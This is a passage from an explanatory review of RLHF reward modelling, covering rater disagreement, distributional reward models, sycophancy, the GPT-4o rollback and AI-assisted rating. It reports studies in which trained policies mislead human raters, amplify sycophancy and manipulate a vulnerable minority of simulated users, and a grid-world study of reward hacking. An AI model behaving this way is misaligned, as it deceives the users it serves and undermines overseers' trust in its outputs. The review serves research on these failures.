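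AI judges were no better at reflecting disagreement. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when raters were divided (73.8% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant, so a policy trained on its scores would learn not to ask.

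### Doubt about the split and the split itself

Suppose five raters compare two responses and three of them prefer A. The share of all raters who prefer A could easily be 40% or 90% instead of 60%, because a sample of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 500 raters, the standard error would fall to about 2 points. If the share then turned out to be 90%, the original split was mostly chance, but if it stayed at 60%, the extra data would only confirm that people are divided.

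Epistemic uncertainty is the doubt that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain. The variance of an ensemble's scores mainly measures the epistemic kind, because reward models that have all learned that 60% of raters prefer A will give similar scores even though the raters disagree.

A reward model represents the remaining split correctly if it is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts that 60% of raters will prefer a response, 60% do.

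Calibration checks can mislead. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a model that predicts the majority's choice with 100% confidence has no calibration error when the test uses majority labels. Yet such a model misses every disagreement. A model can also be right on average but wrong about every comparison. This happens if raters are unanimous on half the comparisons and evenly split on the other half, and the model predicts a 75% preference every time. A developer needs several ratings of the same comparison to detect this error.

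### Majority labels and soft labels

Developers often lose the split before training begins, because they reduce several ratings to the majority's choice. A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each response:

| Raters for A and B | Majority label for A | Soft label for A | Best score gap with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 100% | No upper limit |
| 4 and 1 | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
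| 3 and 2 | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart as hard for a 3–2 split as for a unanimous vote. Even preferences of 51% and 99% become the same label, as Hahami and colleagues note. With the soft label, the loss for a 3–2 split is

−0.6 log sigmoid(g) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−g)

where g is the score of A minus the score of B. This is lowest when sigmoid(g) = 0.6. A wider gap increases the loss from the two dissenting raters by more than it reduces the loss from the other three.

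This loss is the same as the average loss over the five individual ratings, so a developer can get the same effect by training on every rating separately. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) confirmed this for image classification, where training on individual votes matched training on soft labels when all the votes were available.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every rating, its average predicted preference for the chosen response fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref comparisons with a clear winner. But the model became no better at telling comparisons that divided raters from the rest. One reason is that a single score per response can't distinguish an even split among raters from agreement that the responses are tied, since the right prediction is 50% in both cases.

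Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct training target, and that this explains why soft labels improve calibration. But in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, soft labels changed which comments the model and raters agreed on more than they changed how closely the two agreed overall.

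### Predicting a spread of scores

Instead of a single score, a reward model can predict a range of scores that different people might give. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed this to deal with hidden context, which is anything that affects a rating but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

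Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps. The model can learn these spreads even from one rating per comparison, because a response that divides raters loses unexpectedly often to weak responses and wins unexpectedly often against strong ones. The spread represents differences between ratings, so it need not disappear with unlimited data.

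A developer can then optimise a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a polite refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The dangerous answer has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

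Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on human comparisons of an assistant's replies. Raters had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't include which criterion was used for each comparison. The researchers then took prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

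| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low quantile of the predicted spread nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy by two points. Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. The reward model made these choices between ready-made responses, and the researchers didn't train a policy against it.

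A low quantile protects people who would strongly object to a response, but it can also work against a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information raises the score by 10 points for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Including it raises the average score by 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it.

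If leaving the information out scores 0 for everyone, including it has a low quantile of −1, so the cautious rule leaves it out too. Now suppose that for low-income users, including it scores 0 and leaving it out scores −10. Each person's preferences are unchanged, but the low quantiles are now −1 for including it and −10 for leaving it out, so the rule includes it. Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so we can't tell from the ratings which version is right.

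### Telling a split from a tie

Zhang and colleagues improved on this approach by using several ratings per comparison and the strength of each preference. Their model also predicts a mean and standard deviation for each response's score. A difference in score of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the raters' actual labels.

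This distinguishes raters who agree that two responses are about equal from raters who disagree strongly, which a single score cannot do. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of raters will call a tie. If the average is still zero but the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call a tie and 62% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses.

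The researchers tested how well each model could identify comparisons on which raters significantly preferred opposite responses. The detection score in the table is the chance that the model ranks such a comparison as more divided than one chosen at random from the rest, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
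|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, every rating | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' normal distribution | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' normal distribution | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Separate probability for each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues' normal-distribution model detected some of the disagreement without losing accuracy. But the best detection score was only 0.648, so a developer who used these models to filter out comparisons on which raters disagreed would miss many of them and discard many on which raters agreed.

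### Using the strength of a preference

A single rater can also indicate how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) uses ratings on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Developers often assign hand-picked numbers to such ratings. One method, for example, assigns a preference probability of 0.95 to the strongest rating and 0.65 to the weakest. These probabilities are also called soft labels, but they represent how strongly one person prefers a response, not how many people prefer it.

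Afsharrad and colleagues' method learns the boundaries between levels from the data. Suppose the boundaries on the positive side are at score gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones on the negative side. For a true gap of 1, the chance of the rating just above "about equal" is

sigmoid(1.5 − 1) − sigmoid(0.5 − 1) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

The same calculation gives a 20% chance of "about equal" and an 18% chance that the rater prefers the other response.

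With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When it preferred the wrong response, it scored that response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley-Terry. Large mistakes give a policy the most to exploit, so this could matter for over-optimisation. However, a model that compressed all its scores would also have smaller gaps, so the fall in the number of errors is easier to interpret. The method's lead was less consistent against methods with hand-chosen numbers. Its main version had the best overall score in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training data and benchmark.

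The learned boundaries also compensated for some rating errors. Shifting every label by one level or replacing 25% of labels at random hardly changed accuracy. But the method gives each response one score, so it can't represent two groups with strong and opposite preferences. The researchers tested only reward models, not policies trained against them.

### What does a rating measure?

All these methods try to preserve what raters said, which is worth doing only if the ratings are meaningful. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing ratings to one winner discards valid answers. In their example, Malaysia's independence could date from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged three responses to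 each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since these often gave coherent practical or cultural grounds for accepting a response that didn't come first. The study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

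Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the opposite worry, that some ratings don't express a preference at all. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. One rater saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a dataset of harm ratings, another rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference made up on the spot. These shares apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent.

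Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. The scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

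Some ratings are also mistaken. In one divided HelpSteer2 comparison, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who preferred that response for its mathematics was wrong, whatever their values. Calibration means matching the raters, including their errors, so if 40% of them made this mistake, a perfectly calibrated reward model would predict a 40% preference for the wrong answer.

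In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) proposes handling disagreement according to the role raters play. If they are standing in for the developer or giving evidence about a fact, it can make sense to treat dissent as error and take the majority answer. If they are giving evidence about a community's standards, the developer wants to know what percentage gave each answer. If they have authority to decide how the system should behave, the right rule depends on what is fair. Coyne recommends separating these questions, so a developer might use a majority or an expert to judge accuracy but keep the full distribution of ratings for tone.

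Current methods often apply one rule to all disagreement. Huang and colleagues give contested comparisons less weight, while *SHALA-LLM* (2026) gives contested items more. Either rule could be right for some comparisons and wrong for others.

### Does representing disagreement reduce over-optimisation?

Preserving rater disagreement in the training labels could plausibly reduce over-optimisation. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a longer answer when accuracy is equal, and 95% prefer an accurate answer when length is equal. A calibrated reward model would give length a bonus of 0.41 and accuracy a bonus of 2.94. Training on majority labels could make the two bonuses similar, so a policy would gain much more from padding its answers than it would under the calibrated model.

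However, optimisation magnifies even a calibrated reward gap, just as it can turn a slight preference for lists into a habit. Suppose the original policy gives two responses equally often and raters split 60–40. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a fully optimised policy gives the more popular response 98% of the time. Best-of-n always picks it when both are sampled. To keep the policy's answers as varied as the raters' preferences, a developer would have to change the optimisation as well as the reward model.

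The closest direct evidence comes from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which learns a distribution of rewards from ordinary comparisons and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty during policy training. Policies trained this way improved for more steps before quality fell than those trained with a standard reward model, and they had the highest win rate among the methods tested. But the measured uncertainty rises with unfamiliar responses as well as with inconsistent labels, so the benefit could come mainly from avoiding unfamiliar responses, which an ensemble can also do.

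Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does separate the two sources, though not in language models. The method divides an action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with disagreement:

adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement between several learned value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement between raters, and λ, α and β are weights. In the simplest test, an agent moved around a grid with a trap that offered a tempting reward. On average, the agent visited the trap 16.2 times without discounting, 9 times with discounting for rater disagreement only, 4 times with discounting for model disagreement only, and close to 0 times with discounting for both.

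Singha simulated three raters and designed them to disagree at the traps, so σ_h marked the places the agent should avoid. Real raters may agree on a bad response and disagree about a good one. The formula also fails for negative values. With λ = 5, α = β = 0.5 and a rater disagreement of 2, a value of −4 becomes −0.67, so the disputed action ranks above an undisputed one worth −1. Language-model rewards have an arbitrary zero point and are often negative, so a developer would need to change the formula before using it with them.

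Good calibration on rated comparisons is also weak evidence that a reward model will be reliable on the unfamiliar responses that optimisation finds, and Liu and colleagues stress that this reliability is what matters. A more direct test would give simulated raters different tastes, train reward models on either majority or soft labels, and track real quality as optimisation increases. Some raters would also need to make factual mistakes, to check whether preserving disagreement protects legitimate preferences or gives the policy more errors to exploit.

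## When all raters make the same mistake: persuasive wrong answers and the GPT-4o rollback of 2025

Neither preserving disagreement nor hiring more raters helps when most raters agree on the wrong answer, because majority voting removes only the mistakes that a minority makes and entrenches the rest. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of approving a certain wrong answer, a majority of 25 raters will approve it only 15% of the time. If the answer is more convincing and the chance is 60%, the majority will approve it 85% of the time.

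Optimisation can make such mistakes more common after the developer has collected the ratings. Suppose 5% of a policy's wrong answers are so persuasive that raters approve them 80% of the time, while they approve the rest 30% of the time. Overall, they approve 32.5% of wrong answers. If training makes the persuasive ones 20 times as likely relative to the rest, the overall rate rises to 56%, although the raters judge as before. A developer who measured the raters' error rate only before training would underestimate the rate afterwards.

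### Raters who approve more wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured such a change with human raters by comparing policies before and after PPO on two tasks with known right answers.

In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python solution to a hard problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each solution and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which policy had produced an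 output.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

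Raters' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points after training with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming, but correctness barely improved. The next table shows how often a rater approved a wrong output on questions that both policies got wrong. The last two columns show how often a majority of five raters would approve one, calculated as if raters erred independently and every wrong output were equally convincing.

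| Task | One rater, before | One rater, after | Majority of five, before | Majority of five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 33% | 77% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% | 84% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 16% | 46% |

Real outputs differ in how convincing they are, so a vote would change these rates less than the calculation suggests. It would still have corrected some of the errors on questions before training and added to them after training. With the task-specific reward, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

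Between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programming results also show that raters didn't err independently. A rater's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, so if errors were independent, two raters' verdicts should have had a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual figure was 0.63. Raters must have been reacting in the same way to something other than correctness. A good candidate is whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts.

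After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One rater wrote four tests, saw a program pass them all and was certain it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. In question answering, the arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable.

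Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness. Correctness then improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase in rater error.

### What the policy could not see

The reward was more flawed than the paper made clear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy received only the opening of each passage during training, which wasn't enough to work out the answer for about 87% of questions. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy could therefore learn to sound right even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

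Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer policy that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that the original researchers consider the limited information realistic, since human raters can't check long texts either.

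The critique didn't repeat the human study, so the measured error rates stand, but it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces errors on this scale. The question-answering results are best read as measuring how badly raters do when a policy can gain only by persuading them. The programming result is probably sturdier, because only about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

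A similar situation could arise on any task that is too hard for the policy to solve and for raters to check. An ensemble wouldn't have helped here, because five reward models without access to the passage can't check an answer against it. Giving raters more time or AI assistance might have helped.

### Raters' preference for agreement

A policy can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which response the rater chose. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of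 being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

In a second experiment, five raters compared two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, one correcting it and one agreeing with it persuasively. The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, even when their choices were combined by majority vote. This was a severe test, because a model told to deceive wrote the agreeing responses, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and the raters couldn't look anything up.

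Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI judge to assess both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

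| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that raters generally reward flattery. That seems right, but optimisation can magnify a weak preference, as it did with lists. When the two HH-RLHF responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, full optimisation would multiply that response's odds by about 35. This is harmless if the reward model favours agreement only when the user is right. The danger, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise, is that the model learns from users' valid claims to reward agreement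 in general.

Existing reward models seem to favour agreement with a user's mistake on some prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

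Average scores predict the effect of light optimisation, but strong optimisation depends more on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that full optimisation with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of agreement by

(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting responses)

Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Correcting responses then score higher on average, at 1 against 0.2. If 20% of the original policy's responses agree with the user, optimisation with β = 1 lowers that share to 13%. Stronger optimisation, with β = 0.2, raises it to 79%, because the agreeing responses that score 2 now make up most of the output. A developer could see sycophancy fall under light optimisation and wrongly expect it to keep falling.

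Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent any increase. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio above, or 0.54 in the second case. They didn't train a policy with this penalty. To apply it, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong, which they can't learn from the reward scores.

### When users are the raters

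People may be especially poor judges of responses about themselves. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

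Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer responses that share it. The large gap for Chatbot Arena in the table fits this idea, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

Averaging over users can also fail when only a few of them make the mistake. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave well with everyone else. Each response got feedback only from the user who received it, so the other 98% could not outvote a manipulated user.

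### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and it gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

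OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

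Before launch, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision.

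The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward signal, because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a more sycophantic model does better in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more likely to make different mistakes from the users, so their doubts deserved extra weight despite their small number.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

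OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try new versions early. Most of these changes concern testing, but OpenAI's first account also included a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, which is the change that bears most directly on the reward.

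### When another signal helps

An additional signal can make a reward worse even if it contains useful information. Suppose the errors of the primary signal have variance v₁, those of the new signal have variance v₂, and their covariance is c. If the new signal gets a share w of the total weight, the combined error has variance

(1 − w)² v₁ + w² v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

which is smallest at

w = (v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

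Suppose the primary signal has error variance v₁ = 1 and the new signal has v₂ = 4. If their errors are independent, the best weight for the new signal is 20%, which lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8. Above 40%, the combination is worse than the primary signal alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance c is 1 and the best weight is zero. So the new signal helps only if its errors are not too correlated with the primary signal's and its weight is not too large.

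The weight matters even more when the new signal has a consistent bias and the developer optimises hard, because a modest increase could then turn a safe signal into a serious problem. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.5 above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 1.5 higher. The honest response leads by 0.1 when user feedback has 20% of the weight, but trails by 0.1 when it has 30%. If the original policy flatters users 10% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, full optimisation reduces that share to 1.5% at the lower feedback weight and raises it to 45% at the higher one.

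We can't tell whether this happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a controlled comparison of the signals. Its explanation is an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once. To separate the effects of user feedback, memory and newer data, OpenAI would have had to train and compare eight versions, one for each combination.

Memory is a plausible alternative cause of the sycophancy, or at least a contributor. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points with no further training. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't report how sycophancy changed during training, so we can't tell from the incident whether the thumbs-up signal would have been safe with a lower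 weight or less optimisation.

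## Giving human raters AI help: the fact-checking experiments and the eight-dataset follow-up

Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved wrong answers partly because they couldn't check a long passage or a complicated program in the time they had. An AI assistant could do some of the checking for them, but a rater who accepts the assistant's mistakes will repeat them in the rating instead of correcting them.

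In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, raters became more accurate when they saw evidence that an AI system had found on the web. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they accepted many of its mistakes. In a larger follow-up on eight datasets, raters with AI help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than raters without help.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers by pointing out bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of it. They could easily tell which critiques had found the bugs because they had inserted them themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it.

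In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than paid contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. A second person preferred their critiques to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time. Contractors with this help invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone and found about as many real ones.

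The critic was also run on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have believed the critic's reports of nonexistent bugs, which OpenAI acknowledges sometimes happens.

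McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved ratings, because that would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce new consistent biases into the ratings.

### Fact-checkers who make the same mistakes

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how far raters adopt an assistant's errors. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and asked people and an AI to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

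The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts step by step. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

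The researchers recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and let them search the web. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Five raters with independent errors and an accuracy of 75.1% would reach about 90% by majority vote, so the real majority fell about nine points short. This is most likely because mistakes cluster on certain sentences. Suppose each rater is right 87.5% of the time on four fifths of the sentences, but only 25% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the obvious search results are misleading. The average rater is then right 75% of the time. A majority of five is right on 98% of the easier sentences and 10% of the harder ones, or 81% overall, close to the observed figure. More raters wouldn't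 help in this example, because even a very large group's majority vote would be right only 80% of the time.

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote, which would imply less clustering. But a later round showed a similar shortfall. Single raters were right 82.7% of the time, so a majority vote of three independent raters would be right 92% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence, was right 85.8% of the time.

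### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Hybrid rating takes each label from whichever source is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the raters' majority vote otherwise, which sent 280 sentences to people. The AI's accuracy on the other sentences follows from the published figures:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Accuracy of raters' majority |
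|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | Not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People also found the 280 sentences harder than average, but the AI's accuracy dropped much further. The gain from hybrid rating is the share of items that go to people, multiplied by their lead over the AI on those items:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or by about 30 sentences.

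Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. However, hybrid rating beat the AI alone over a range of cut-offs below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular cut-off.

A bigger limitation is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only 111 of those were among the 280 given to raters. Even if raters had judged all 280 correctly, hybrid accuracy would have been 93.5%, because the other 125 mistakes would have remained.

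### Evidence helps, but verdicts mislead

AI help could easily have made raters worse on the low-confidence sentences, since the AI was less accurate on them than people were. To test this, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often single raters were right on the 280 sentences in three of the groups:

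| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The paper doesn't state the last figure, but it follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI assistant's answer when it is wrong and the rater alone would have done better. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts clearly caused over-reliance. Those raters did about 15 points better where the AI was right but 16 points worse where it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. The evidence consisted of word-for-word quotes from web pages, which could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion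 from them.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes raise overall accuracy. The gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the only significant gain among nine forms of help. If none of the nine had any effect, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about one time in five. The drop in accuracy from showing reasoning and verdicts had a p-value below 0.001.

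If the rates in the table stayed the same however reliable the AI was, showing raters its verdict would be the best choice for almost no sentences. It would beat showing evidence alone only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and above about 76% the AI's own verdict would be more accurate than a single rater with either kind of help. Jain and colleagues later tried using different displays at different confidence levels, but this didn't beat using one display throughout.

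They also tested a form of debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters where the AI was right, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as any other, so raters may have ignored it.

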